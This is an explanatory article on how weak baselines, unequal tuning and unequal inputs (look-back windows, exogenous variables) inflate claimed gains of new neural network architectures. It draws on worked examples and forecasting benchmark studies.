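# Weak baselines and unequal inputs in comparisons of neural network architectures

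## What a comparison with a baseline is meant to show

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples. A training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs come close to the right answers. The network's *architecture* is its design: which operations it applies to its input and in what order. Researchers often propose new architectures, and their evidence is nearly always a table in which the new network scores better than an existing method, the *baseline*. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a baseline as a reference point for judging another model, usually a more complex one.

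Someone reading a table that compares a new architecture with a baseline wants to know whether the new design is better, but the experiment shows only that one trained model made smaller errors than another on a particular dataset. The two models may differ in many ways besides their design, and any of those differences can produce the gap in error.

### How researchers test a new architecture

Suppose a team wants to forecast a town's electricity demand for each hour of tomorrow. It has five years of hourly records and has designed a new network for the job. The team trains several versions of the network on the first three years (the training data), picks the version with the lowest error on the fourth year (the validation data), and evaluates only that version on the fifth year (the test data). The University of Washington's course *Machine Learning (CSE 446)* teaches this procedure. If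 the team instead tried fifty versions and kept whichever did best on the fifth year, part of the winner's score would be due to luck with that year. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur, 2019) lists choosing a model on the test data among the ways to get results that look too good.

When many teams work on the same problem, they often share a benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give it four parts: a learning problem, a dataset already split into training and evaluation data, a metric, and a public leaderboard. The score is an average over the test cases:

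$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the trained model, $x_i$ is its input in case $i$, $y_i$ is the right answer, and $\ell$ is the penalty for missing it. For the town, $\ell$ could be the gap in megawatts between the forecast and the actual demand. The average estimates how large the model's error would be on fresh cases from the same source. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the estimate is sound if the test data are independent of the model, if the cases are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and if there are enough of them. (Hourly demand meets the middle condition rather badly, since a heat wave lasts for days.)

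The team then publishes its results. The numbers are made up.

| Model | Average error on the test year (megawatts) |
|---|---|
| Same hour last week | 6.1 |
| Linear regression | 4.9 |
| Standard network | 4.2 |
| New network | 3.6 |

The new model usually goes in the last row of the table. Most readers will attribute the 0.6-megawatt difference between the last two rows to the new design.

There is some reason to take such rankings seriously. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that the order of models usually carries over from one dataset to another, though their accuracy figures seldom do. Researchers retrained the best-known image architectures of the 2010s on ImageNot, a noisy web collection that its makers designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, and the models ranked in the same order.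 But a stable order doesn't show why a model ranks where it does. A network introduced with a better training procedure could keep its rank across datasets because of that procedure. The essay also warns that today's language models train on huge web crawls whose contents outsiders cannot check, so a worse model may rank higher because its training data prepared it better for the test.

Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that scores support a broader conclusion only when combined with explicit assumptions. They accept that a sound benchmark can show that one architecture has lower error than its competitors on a given problem. But to attribute the lower error to the architecture's design, the models compared must not differ in any other way that matters.

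### What has to be equal

Suppose that the team's two networks did differ in other ways, beginning with their *input information*, which is everything a model can draw on for a prediction, including its inputs at test time and its training examples. For each forecast, the new network received the past thirty days of demand, the day of the week, and tomorrow's predicted temperature. The stretch of past demand is its *look-back window*, and the other two inputs are *exogenous variables*, meaning inputs other than the series itself. The standard network received only four days of demand. It was a *reduced-input baseline*, one that gets only part of the data available to the new model, whether by accident or by design. If a cold front is forecast for tomorrow, the standard network cannot take it into account, whatever its architecture.

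The Well is a 15-terabyte collection of physics simulations. The baselines published with it receive up to four successive states of a physical system and predict the next. From several states, a network can estimate how fast things are changing, which is much harder from one. In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026) retrained one of these baselines with a single state as input, so that no improvement could be attributed to extra input.

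Training data must match too. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a protocol for testing new designs of large language models in which the new design and its baseline share the same training text, validation data and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into units). The experiments in *Physics of Language Models* (2025) also use fixed random seeds, so every model trains on identical sequences of data.

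Models can also differ in their *training recipe*, which is everything about training other than the architecture, including the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters), the schedule, the number of steps, and data augmentation (making extra examples by altering existing ones). This can easily happen even in a careful study. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two language models of about seven billion parameters: the existing Olmo 3, and a new model that replaces three quarters of the attention layers, which look back at earlier words directly, with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary forward. On a test of handling long texts, at the longest length, the new model scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. But the two had been adapted to long texts by different procedures. With Olmo 3's older procedure, the new model scored 76.9, so 6.0 points of the 14.1-point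 gain remain when the procedure is the same. The other 8.1 points came with the newer procedure, for which the paper gives no Olmo 3 result. Merrill and colleagues suspect that the newer procedure suits recurrent layers especially well, in which case part of the 8.1 points comes from the combination of architecture and procedure.

*Hyperparameters* are settings that a team chooses before training, such as the number of layers or the learning rate (the size of each adjustment). *Hyperparameter tuning* means trying several settings of a model and keeping the one that scores best on validation data, and the *tuning budget* is the number of settings tried or the computing time spent trying them. Suppose the electricity team tried sixty settings for its own network but ran the standard one only once, with its default settings. Minhas and colleagues describe this kind of comparison, between a tuned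 model and others left on their defaults, and call a comparison fair only if all methods get the same level of optimization.

The Well presented its baselines as low-effort illustrations, with little or no tuning, but later papers treated the scores as the standard to beat. Pincha and colleagues tried tens of settings per dataset for one existing architecture, under the original limit of twelve hours per run. Even with the shorter input, their errors were lower than those of both published versions of that architecture on 15 of 17 tasks, and on one task the error fell by a factor of more than 75. The published versions were *weak baselines*, meaning that their reported scores were much worse than the same or another established method could reach on the task. A new design that beats a weak baseline may be no improvement. Pincha and colleagues also ask readers not to adopt their numbers as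 the new standard, because their search was coarse and they trained each chosen model only once. Two runs that start from different random numbers give slightly different scores, so it takes several runs to establish a narrow margin.

Researchers disagree about what equal tuning means. *Physics of Language Models* trains every architecture with the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps, for fairness. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* advises tuning the learning rate separately for each architecture, because the best value generally depends on the architecture. Google's rule seems better, since a shared setting favours whichever architecture it suits. But separate tuning requires more training runs, and Google concedes that the more settings a team tries to tune, the greater the risk of tuning some of them badly.

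Because tuning can take a lot of compute, Wang and colleagues define three levels of effort. At the lowest level, the new design uses the baseline's best model size, amount of training text, learning rate and batch size. The middle level searches again for the model size and amount of text, and the highest level searches for all the settings. Inherited settings favour the baseline, so a win at the lowest level is more convincing than a loss.

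Size and computation matter in a comparison because a larger network trained with more computation will often score better whatever its design. Merrill and colleagues reduced their new model until it had 7.0 billion parameters, against Olmo 3's 6.8 billion, and trained at about the same speed. Wang and colleagues compare designs at five amounts of computation, from 10^18 to 10^20 arithmetic operations, because a gain at one amount can vanish at another. A time limit is a rougher way to make runs comparable. In twelve hours, Pincha and colleagues' runs completed between 4 and 596 passes over the data, depending on the task. When they allowed thirty-six hours on one task, a larger model with a slower schedule did best, and the error fell by a further factor of 4.7. A score under a time limit therefore depends on the limit as well as the design.

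Finally, both models need the same metric on the same test cases, and the metric has to suit the problem. Minhas and colleagues note that if 2% of people have a disease, a program that labels everyone healthy is 98% accurate. The electricity team might find that its network has a lower average error than the baseline but a higher error at the evening peak, the hour the grid operator cares about most.

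Two kinds of experiment help show where a margin came from. An *ablation* removes or replaces one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. The team could remove the temperature input from its new network and see how much the error rises, or replace the new operation with the standard one and leave the rest unchanged. A *controlled re-comparison* is a later study that runs the new model and the baseline again under matched conditions. Suppose another group gives both networks thirty days of demand, the calendar and the temperature, tries sixty settings for each, and gets errors of 3.7 and 3.6 megawatts. The design then accounted for 0.1 of the original 0.6-megawatt margin.

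### Barzilay's question

In 2005 Hal Daumé, a researcher in natural language processing, gave a talk at MIT on BayeSum, a system that picks out the sentences in a document that best answer a query. It uses relevance judgments, records of which other documents are relevant to the same query. Regina Barzilay, who was in the audience, asked whether any of his baselines had access to the same information as BayeSum. None did, but Daumé had fixed this by the time he published, and he has said the question had a lasting effect on how he thinks about evaluation.

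The published comparison is a good illustration of what the question is for. Daumé and Marcu (2009), in *Bayesian Query-Focused Summarization*, had seven people mark the best sentences for 166 pairs of query and document, and scored each method by how near the top it ranked those sentences. Their plain baseline, KL, compares the words of a sentence with the words of the query. A second version, KL+REL, also uses the relevance judgments, to add likely words to the query. Daumé and Marcu tried several values of its two settings and kept the best by looking at the test answers. That breaks the usual rule, but it does so in the baseline's favour. Scores run from 0 to 100:

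| Method | Uses relevance judgments | Query is a short title | Query has all its fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | No | 19.9 | 36.7 |
| KL+REL | Yes | 31.9 | 36.3 |
| BayeSum | Yes | 41.1 | 44.1 |

When the query is only a title, BayeSum scores 21.2 points higher than KL, the established method. Giving KL the relevance judgments that BayeSum uses closes 12 points of that gap, which leaves about 9 for the new technique. With the full query, the judgments don't improve KL, so BayeSum's lead of nearly 8 points comes from how it uses them. A reader could not have distinguished these two cases from a comparison with KL alone.

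Daumé concluded from the episode that showing a new source of knowledge is useful takes a different experiment from showing a new technique is useful. A team that wants to show that temperature improves demand forecasts should run the same network with and without the temperature, using the run without it as the baseline. To show that a new network is better, the team should give the temperature to both networks. If only the new network gets it, the comparison doesn't show that the architecture caused any improvement.

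A new technique sometimes makes it possible to use data that older methods could not. The fair claim is then that the combination of technique and data works. Daumé still wants researchers to separate the two contributions as far as they can, though he admits that a field favoring new techniques gives them little reason to report that nine tenths of the gain came from the data. He is more doubtful about the demand that every baseline be strong.

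A new model's margin over a baseline can mislead in several ways. The model may win only because it receives an input that the baseline lacks. In forecasting, the inputs often differ in the length of the look-back window or in exogenous variables such as the hour and the weather. A network can also appear to beat a standard scientific or medical method when researchers run that method without an input it normally uses. When the inputs match, the gain sometimes comes from a better training recipe introduced with the new architecture. The baseline may also have been tuned far less than the new model, or may be an old version that better ones have replaced.

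## How missing input becomes an apparent gain

The standard network in the electricity example receives only the previous four days of demand, so it must make the same forecast for any two days that follow identical demand histories over that period. If a cold front arrives on one of those days and demand jumps, the network will be wrong about at least one of them. The inputs determine the lowest average error any model can reach, and removing a useful input raises that minimum. The minimum is therefore lower for a new network with an extra useful input than for its baseline.

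### The lowest error an input allows

When the answer is a category, statisticians call this minimum the *Bayes error*. Suppose the electricity team only has to predict whether tomorrow's peak will pass a warning level, and that among days with a certain history it does so 30% of the time. The best prediction for those days is "no", and it is wrong for 30% of them. The Bayes error is the average of these unavoidable shares over all the inputs that can occur:

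$$L^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\min(\eta(X),\, 1-\eta(X))\big]$$

Here $X$ is the input and $\eta(X)$ is the probability that the answer is "yes" given that input.

When the target $Y$ is a number and the penalty is the square of the error, the best forecast is the average of $Y$ over all cases with the same input. The minimum is the variance that remains around those averages, the expected conditional variance of the target:

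$$R^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]$$

Either minimum is a floor under the error. A model's actual error is the floor plus a shortfall, the extra error from using the input less well than possible. A better architecture, a better training recipe or more tuning can reduce the shortfall, but none of them can change the floor.

Removing or summarising an input can only raise the floor or leave it where it is. Suppose the team replaces yesterday's 24 hourly values with their average. Any forecasting rule that works from the average could also work from the hourly values, since it could begin by averaging them. The best rule for the hourly values is therefore at least as good as the best rule for the average. The same argument covers deleting an input or shortening a history, and Györfi, Linder and Walk (2023), in *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference*,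 prove it for any penalty. For squared error, the rise in the floor when a summary $Z$ replaces the input $X$ is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid Z)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z]\big)^2\Big]$$

The right-hand side is the average squared gap between the best forecast from the full input and the best forecast from the summary. If the two forecasts always agree, the summary has lost nothing that matters for this target, and the lowest achievable error stays the same.

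Information theory has a parallel result, the *data processing inequality*. For any $Z$ computed from $X$ alone, $I(Z,Y) \le I(X,Y)$, where the mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The inequality concerns information, not error, but *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) proves the matching statement for the Bayes error with two classes.

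Researchers rarely know the lowest error an input allows, because it depends on the true probabilities, and no method estimates it reliably for every problem. A baseline's error might be high because its input allows nothing better or because it is a poor model. To find out which, researchers have to rerun the baseline with the missing input.

### Input that is gone and input that is only rearranged

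Two models can receive their input in different forms and still have the same floor on their error. Flattening an image, which means writing out its pixels as one long list, leaves the floor unchanged because anyone who knows the order of the list can rebuild the picture. Averaging a day's demand does lose information, since nobody can recover the evening peak from the daily mean. Truncation, as when one forecasting model gets a shorter look-back window than another, also loses information.

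Flattening makes learning harder. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) trained plain networks on flattened images. These networks have no built-in notion of which pixels are neighbours, and would learn equally well if the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the best of them reached 75.4% accuracy. A standard convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position in the image, reached 93.2%. Both used data augmentation, and neither was trained on other images. A larger plain network, trained on about 12 million other images before being adapted to CIFAR-10, reached 94.2%. The flattened list contained the information, but the plain network needed far more examples to learn how to use it.

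Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, prove that a fully connected network can need far more training examples than a convolutional one. In their task, the label depends on whether the squares of the first half of the input values add up to more than the squares of the second half. The number of examples needed by a fully connected network trained in the usual way grows with the square of the number of input values, while the number needed by a small convolutional network does not grow at all. The difference arises because ordinary training of a fully connected network gives the same predictions if all the data is first rotated in the same way, so it cannot take advantage of how the input values are grouped. Both networks receive the same input, and the lowest achievable error is zero for both.

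Flattening an image keeps every pixel value, so a convolutional network that beats a fully connected one on flattened images does so because of its design, at least for that amount of training data. If the baseline had received a blurred or shrunken image, the result would be much weaker evidence for the design.

Some cases are harder to classify. Many image networks first cut a picture into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. *Scaling Laws in Patchification* (2025) treats this step as lossy compression, and reports that accuracy kept rising as the patches shrank to single pixels, reaching 84.6% on the ImageNet benchmark with 50,176 patches per image. Smaller patches also mean a longer sequence, which might help by itself. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) describes a control for this in which stretching coarse patches into a longer sequence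 brought only small gains, while cutting finer patches from the image brought much larger ones, so the finer detail accounts for most of the improvement. But coarse patches may only make that detail harder to learn from, rather than destroy it. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours holds 768 numbers, and a common size of network stores each patch as 768 numbers, so in principle no detail has to be lost.

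### A worked example

Suppose that tomorrow's demand, measured from its usual level, is

$$Y = A + B + \text{noise}$$

where $A$ is the part that recent demand reveals, $B$ is the effect of tomorrow's weather, and the noise is unpredictable. The three are independent and average zero, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.5. For a model that receives only $A$, the best forecast is $A$ itself. It misses $B$ and the noise, so the floor is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. For a model that receives both, the floor is 0.5.

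A paper reports that the standard network, which receives only $A$, has an average squared error of 1.55, and that a new network, which receives $A$ and $B$, has an error of 0.60. That is a cut of 61%. Even a perfect baseline would have stood at 1.5, and the new network would still have cut the error by 60%. Another group then runs the two combinations that the paper left out:

| Architecture | Receives A only | Receives A and B |
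|---|---|---|
| Old | 1.55 | 0.62 |
| New | 1.52 | 0.60 |

The paper compared the top left cell with the bottom right one. Giving $B$ to the old network lowers its error from 1.55 to 0.62, a gain of 0.93. Switching to the new design then lowers it from 0.62 to 0.60, a gain of 0.02. About 98% of the total gain of 0.95 therefore came from the input. The new design is still slightly better, since it reduces the error above the floor from 0.12 to 0.10, but this improvement is much smaller than the 61% in the abstract suggests.

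The split depends a little on the order of the changes. If the group switches to the new design first, the error falls from 1.55 to 1.52, which credits 0.03 to the design, and adding $B$ then accounts for 0.92. A difference of 0.01 hardly matters. But suppose the old network made poor use of $B$ and scored 1.10 with both inputs, with the other three cells unchanged:

| Order of the changes | Credit to the input | Credit to the design |
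|---|---|---|
| Input first, then design | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Design first, then input | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Average of the two | 0.685 | 0.265 |

The new design now gains 0.03 without $B$ and 0.50 with it. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the design makes $B$ usable. This is Daumé's case of a technique and a data source that work in combination.

Banks face the same problem when they have to explain why this quarter's forecast differs from the last one. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) shows that replacing inputs one at a time always accounts for the whole gap, but that the amount credited to each input can change materially with the order of replacement. The usual remedy is the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory that averages each factor's credit over every possible order, as in the last row of the table. The amount of training required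 grows quickly with the number of factors. If two models differ in input, training recipe, tuning and design, there are 24 orders to average and 16 combinations to train.

Nobody who changes only the design in this example will observe the average gain of 0.265. The four errors are more useful than any single split, because a reader can see from them that the effects of the design and the input depend on each other.

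Inputs can overlap as well as reinforce each other. *ModelLens* (2026) describes a system that recommends AI models for a given task, partly from each model's name and description. Either input helps a good deal alone, but adds much less when the system already has the other. A researcher who removes one input at a time will underestimate how much each one helps.

### Input against design in a game-playing network

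Jiang (2026), in *Using Action-Conditioned Lookahead in a Learned Game Policy*, filled in a two-by-two table of this kind for a network that plays Tank Trouble, a game in which two tanks fire ricocheting shells at each other in a maze. Before each move, a simulator tries holding each of the nine possible movements for up to 0.96 seconds and scores its safety from −1 to 1. The scores can take two routes. They can enter with the network's other inputs, where all its later layers can use them, or they can go straight to the output, where the program multiplies them by a single learned number and adds them to the network's own ratings of the actions. Jiang trained versions with neither route, with each alone, and with both.

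Every version started from the same network, which already had about 405 million steps of training, and continued for another 4.2 million. The opponents were Laika, a program that follows hand-written rules, and Killfield, which plans by simulating its options. Jiang repeated the continuation with three random seeds per version, then played 2,000 games against Laika and 1,000 against Killfield for each seed. These are the average win rates, in percent:

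| Version | Against Laika | Against Killfield |
|---|---|---|
| No safety scores | 66.3 | 51.3 |
| Scores added at the output | 67.0 | 53.5 |
| Scores as inputs | 75.8 | 58.6 |
| Both routes | 77.1 | 60.9 |

Shared access to the scores as inputs raised the win rate by 9.5 points against Laika and 7.3 points against Killfield. The direct path to the output raised it by 0.7 points against Laika and 2.2 points against Killfield. The gain from input access was at least 7 points for every seed against both opponents, while the gain from the direct path ranged from −0.5 to 5.2 points, so the direct path's effect could easily be zero.

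This case differs slightly from the worked example because the direct path also carries the safety scores, so a network with only that path still has the information. The cleanest test of the path's design is to compare the third and fourth rows, where both networks receive the scores as inputs. The path adds 1.2 and 2.3 points there, about as much as it adds alone. When Jiang switched the path off in trained networks that had both routes, only 4 to 6 of 9,216 decisions changed. When Jiang trained networks with the scores in the wrong order on the direct path but correct in the inputs, they won about as often.

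Against Laika, the same scores raised the win rate by about nine points when supplied by one route and by about one point when supplied by the other. The network needed not only the scores but also to receive them where its layers could combine them with the rest of its input. A further version used the scores only during training, as targets, and its win rate against Laika was 5.0 points lower than that of the version without them. Jiang chose the settings for the version trained on the scores from one short trial, so its result is weak evidence about the method.

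Jiang's three seeds all branch from one network, and the new training was about 1% of the total, so they measure only how much the last stage varies. A network trained from scratch with the scores might behave differently. The study covers one game, and its simulator reproduces the physics exactly, which a robot's simulator would not. The scores also feed the part of the network that estimates how well a game is going, which guides learning, so the experiment doesn't show whether access to the scores improved the choice of actions directly or improved the training. Against two opponents absent from training, though, the version with the scores as inputs kept an advantage of 6.5 to 6.8 points.

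### When more input hurts

The argument about floors assumes the best possible use of each input. A real model has to learn from limited examples which inputs to ignore, and it may learn this badly.

Turgeman and Tirer worked this out for a simple problem. Two classes of points are spread around two centres in a space with $d$ dimensions, one for each input value. The classifier estimates each centre from $N$ training examples and assigns a new point to the nearer one. With enough examples it becomes the best possible classifier. Before that, its error is approximately

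$$Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{1 + \left(\frac{d}{2S}+1\right)\frac{1}{N} + \frac{d}{4S}\cdot\frac{1}{N^2}}}\right)$$

where $S$ measures how far apart the classes are, and $Q(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. As $N$ grows, the error approaches the floor, $Q(\sqrt{S})$. For a fixed $S$, extra dimensions only increase the denominator, and with it the error.

When $S = 2.25$, the floor is 6.7%. With 2,000 dimensions and 100 examples per class, the formula gives an error of about 26%. Discarding 1,000 dimensions, while keeping the direction in which the classes differ, lowers the error to about 20% and leaves the floor unchanged. With 10,000 examples per class, the same change lowers the error from 7.1% to 6.9%. Turgeman and Tirer prove that discarding dimensions in this way lowers the error for every finite number of examples, as long as the two classes have equally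 many.

They found the same pattern with real networks. They added noise to CIFAR-10 images, then trained one network on the noisy images and another on images that a separate program had first cleaned. Cleaning cannot add information about an image's category, yet it lowered the error, especially at intermediate amounts of training data. The cleaning program was trained on 15,000 other, clean images, so some of the benefit could have come from the extra data. But the results were similar with a cleaning program trained without any clean images.

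Matching the inputs can therefore make a baseline worse. Zhou and Roy (2026), in *Matched-Input Estimates Differ in Sign Across Architectures*, ran into this with recordings of brain activity. Two large pretrained models take in a wide band of frequencies, 0.1 to 75 hertz, while standard networks for the task (recognising which movement a person is imagining) usually receive 8 to 30 hertz. Zhou and Roy retrained three standard networks on the wide band:

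| Network | Accuracy, narrow band | Accuracy, wide band |
|---|---|---|
| ATCNet | 0.579 | 0.656 |
| ShallowConvNet | 0.645 | 0.608 |
| EEG Conformer | 0.618 | 0.531 |

The extra frequencies helped one network by 0.078 and hurt another by 0.088. The models had only about 230 training examples per person, so few that extra input could do harm. The evidence is weak because there were only nine people, no difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and the two versions of the input also differed in sampling rate and scaling. Even so, Zhou and Roy's practical advice is sound. They recommend matching inputs for several baselines instead of one and reporting raw differences, since a percentage "due to input" means little when the effect changes sign between networks.

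A baseline should therefore be allowed, but not required, to use the extra input. If the baseline performs better on the validation data with the shorter input, the team should report that version, so that the new network is compared with the old design's best version.

### When the baseline should lack the input

A reduced-input baseline is the right control for a claim that the extra input matters, as when the electricity team tests whether temperature improves its forecasts. Such a baseline can also test a benchmark. If a model that ignores the links in a graph predicts as well as models that use them, the benchmark is poor evidence that using the links helps.

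Sometimes researchers restrict the input for every model. *What Survives on Real Drawings* (2026) uses architectural drawings to test a circuit modelled on a fly's visual system. All of the circuit's competitors receive only what the fly's eye would pass on, so the comparison measures what each method can extract from that signal. A network that receives the full image serves as a ceiling, showing how much the restriction lowers performance. The gap between the fly circuit and that ceiling is not evidence of a defect in the circuit's design.

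Removing an input can also answer a practical question. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) examines AI agents that use a tool to turn questions into database queries. Taking the tool away shows how much the agent depends on it, which an engineer needs to know before removing it without a replacement. But the tool gives the agent both information about the database and a particular way of working, so the study adds a third version of the agent, with a read-only substitute that supplies information without the tool itself.

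Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the agent answers 60% of questions correctly with the tool, 70% with the substitute and 58% with neither. The information raises accuracy by 12 points when it comes through the substitute, but by only 2 when it comes through the tool. An engineer who tested only the effect of removing the tool would see accuracy fall by 2 points, and might remove both the tool and the information as nearly useless. The better choice would be to keep the information and change how the agent gets it.

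## Forecasting models given different histories and extra inputs

Researchers have compared forecasting networks on a shared benchmark since 2021, but models in the same table have often received different exogenous variables and look-back windows of different lengths.

### The benchmark

The benchmark, a set of public datasets, became standard after Zhou and colleagues published Informer, a network for long forecasts, in 2021. Informer is a *Transformer*, a network built around attention, like today's language models. Among the datasets, Electricity records the hourly consumption of 321 customers, Traffic records the hourly occupancy of San Francisco freeways at 862 sensors, and Weather contains 21 weather variables measured every ten minutes in Germany. The four ETT datasets track the load and oil temperature of electrical transformers.

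A model receives the last $L$ values of each series, its look-back window, and forecasts the next $H$ values. $H$ is the *horizon*, usually 96, 192, 336 or 720 steps, so on hourly data it runs from four days to thirty. The score is the mean squared error over all $N$ series and all steps of the horizon, averaged over the starting times $t$ in the test period:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{NH}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(x^{i}_{t+h} - \hat{x}^{i}_{t+h}\big)^2$$

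Researchers first rescale every series by its mean and standard deviation in the training data, so the errors have no unit. A forecast that always gave the training average would have an error of about 1 if the test period resembled the training period.

### One-layer models against Transformers

Informer and its successors beat older methods by considerable margins. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) suspected that much of the margin came from how the models produced their forecasts. The older methods in those comparisons all used *iterated* forecasting, in which a model predicts the next time step, treats that prediction as data, predicts the step after it, and so on. Informer and most later Transformers used *direct* forecasting, which produces every step of the horizon at once.

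Small mistakes grow when a model feeds its forecasts back in. Suppose that any deviation of demand from its usual level shrinks by 1% an hour, so the correct hourly multiplier is 0.99, but a model has learned 0.98. Its forecast for the next hour is off by 1% of the current deviation. After 96 hours, the true deviation is 0.99^96, or 38%, of its starting value, while the model predicts 0.98^96, or 14%. A direct model avoids this by learning the 96-hour multiplier from the data. But it has to learn a separate multiplier for every step, so iterated forecasting can be more accurate when the horizon is short and the one-step model is accurate.

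To test the idea, Zeng and colleagues built a direct forecaster with a single layer. Each forecast is a weighted sum of past values:

$$\hat{x}_{t+h} = \sum_{j=1}^{L} w_{h,j}\, x_{t-L+j}$$

The same weights serve every series in a dataset, and the model never combines one series with another. One variant, DLinear, first separates each series into a smooth trend and a remainder and gives each part its own weights. At the 720-step horizon, with a window of 96, DLinear has about 140,000 parameters. FEDformer, the strongest Transformer in the comparison, has 20.7 million. These are the errors at the 96-step horizon:

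| Dataset | DLinear | FEDformer | Repeating the last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 2.723 |
| Electricity | 0.140 | 0.193 | 1.588 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.259 |
| ETTh1 (hourly) | 0.375 | 0.376 | 1.295 |
| Exchange rates | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.081 |

The linear models cut FEDformer's error by 20 to 50% on most tasks. On exchange rates, repeating the last known value did as well as DLinear and much better than any Transformer. These results were strong evidence that the earlier baselines had been weak. They support the explanation about direct forecasting less firmly, because Zeng and colleagues did not run the same model with and without direct forecasting. *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) repeats the explanation but adds that linear models generally struggle with series that have no regular period and with datasets whose series have different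 periods.

The comparison also had unequal inputs. By default, the linear models received 336 past steps and the Transformers 96, but only the Transformers received the date and time of each step. When Zeng and colleagues removed this information on the Traffic dataset, the error rose from 0.629 to 0.681 for Autoformer, another of the Transformers, and from 0.597 to 0.613 for FEDformer.

Zeng and colleagues chose the windows deliberately, arguing that a linear model fits poorly with a short window and that the Transformers overfit, or learn noise, with a long one. In runs with windows from 24 to 720 steps, the linear models improved greatly as the window grew, while the Transformers' errors stayed level or rose. So the comparison gave each model roughly its best window. But the choice affected the ranking. On ETTh1 with a 96-hour window, the plain linear model had an error of 0.400 at the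 shortest horizon, worse than FEDformer's 0.376, and it also lost at the other three horizons.

In one experiment, Zeng and colleagues did keep the window at 96 steps throughout. They replaced Informer's attention layers with linear ones, then removed its other components in stages until a single linear layer remained. On ETTh1 the error fell from 0.865 to 0.613, then 0.454, and finally 0.400. This shows that Informer's extra components made its forecasts worse on that dataset even without a difference in window length, but Informer was a much weaker model than FEDformer.

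### Two replies from the Transformer side

Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) replied with PatchTST in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*. PatchTST cuts each series into overlapping patches of 16 time steps and applies attention to the patches instead of to single steps. It also handles each series separately with the same network, which forecasters call *channel independence*.

Nie and colleagues reran FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer with six input windows from 24 to 720 steps and kept the best result for each. This lowered FEDformer's error on Traffic only slightly, from 0.587 to 0.576. They also gave one version of PatchTST the same 336-step window as DLinear. At the 96-step horizon, its error was 0.367 on Traffic against DLinear's 0.410, and 0.130 on Electricity against 0.140. The two tied at 0.375 on ETTh1. So a Transformer could beat the linear model with an equal history, though by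 much less than the linear model had beaten FEDformer.

In an ablation on Electricity with a 336-hour window, a Transformer with neither patches nor channel independence had an error of 0.205. Patches alone lowered it to 0.196, channel independence alone to 0.136, and both together to 0.130. Most of the improvement over earlier Transformers therefore came from handling each series separately, which the linear models already did.

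Tang and Zhang, in *Unlocking the Power of Patch*, credit patches for most of the success of recent Transformers. The ablation only partly supports this claim, but it holds the window fixed, and patches also make longer windows practical. They cut training time on Traffic by a factor of 22. Patching is therefore another technique that makes more data usable.

Liu and colleagues proposed iTransformer in 2023. It applies ordinary feedforward layers to the history of each series and attention across the series, so one customer's demand can help predict another's.

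### A week that does not fit in the window

Many of the hourly series repeat every week, which is 168 hours. The value one week before hour $t+h$ is at hour $t+h-168$, and a window of $L$ hours begins at hour $t-L+1$. The window therefore contains last week's value only if

$$h > 168 - L$$

A 96-hour input window doesn't include the value from one week earlier for the first 72 hours of the forecast, which is three quarters of a 96-hour forecast. For 336 hours of a 720-hour forecast, the window contains no value from the same hour of any earlier week.

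The effect is easy to calculate in an invented case. A town's demand at noon is always 60 megawatts from Monday to Friday and 40 at weekends. A 96-hour window that ends on Thursday night covers Monday to Thursday, and one that ends on Friday night covers Tuesday to Friday. Both contain four identical weekdays, so a model with no other input must give the same forecast for noon on Friday and noon on Saturday. Its best choice is 50, which is wrong by 10 megawatts each time. The other five nights of the week cause no such confusion, so the lowest possible mean squared error for the next day's noon is

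$$\tfrac{2}{7} \times 10^2 \approx 28.6$$

No architecture can get a lower error with that input. The best linear model gets 31.2, slightly worse, because a weighted sum cannot express the exact rule. With a 168-hour window, the linear model can copy last week's value and make no error. Giving the model the day of the week would also remove the error. A study that gave a complicated network 96 hours and the linear model 336 would report that the linear model is far better, although the network is better when both receive 96 hours.

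Traffic has this weekly pattern. Zeng and colleagues found that DLinear, when trained on it, gave the most weight to the most recent hour in forecasts one, two, three or four weeks ahead. The length of the window has a large effect on Traffic, as the errors for a 96-hour forecast show. DLinear's error with the short window comes from Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026), in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, and the other figures come from Zeng and colleagues and from Nie and colleagues.

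| Model | 96-hour window | 336-hour window |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.648 | 0.410 |
| FEDformer | 0.587 | 0.597 |
| PatchTST without patches | 0.518 | 0.397 |

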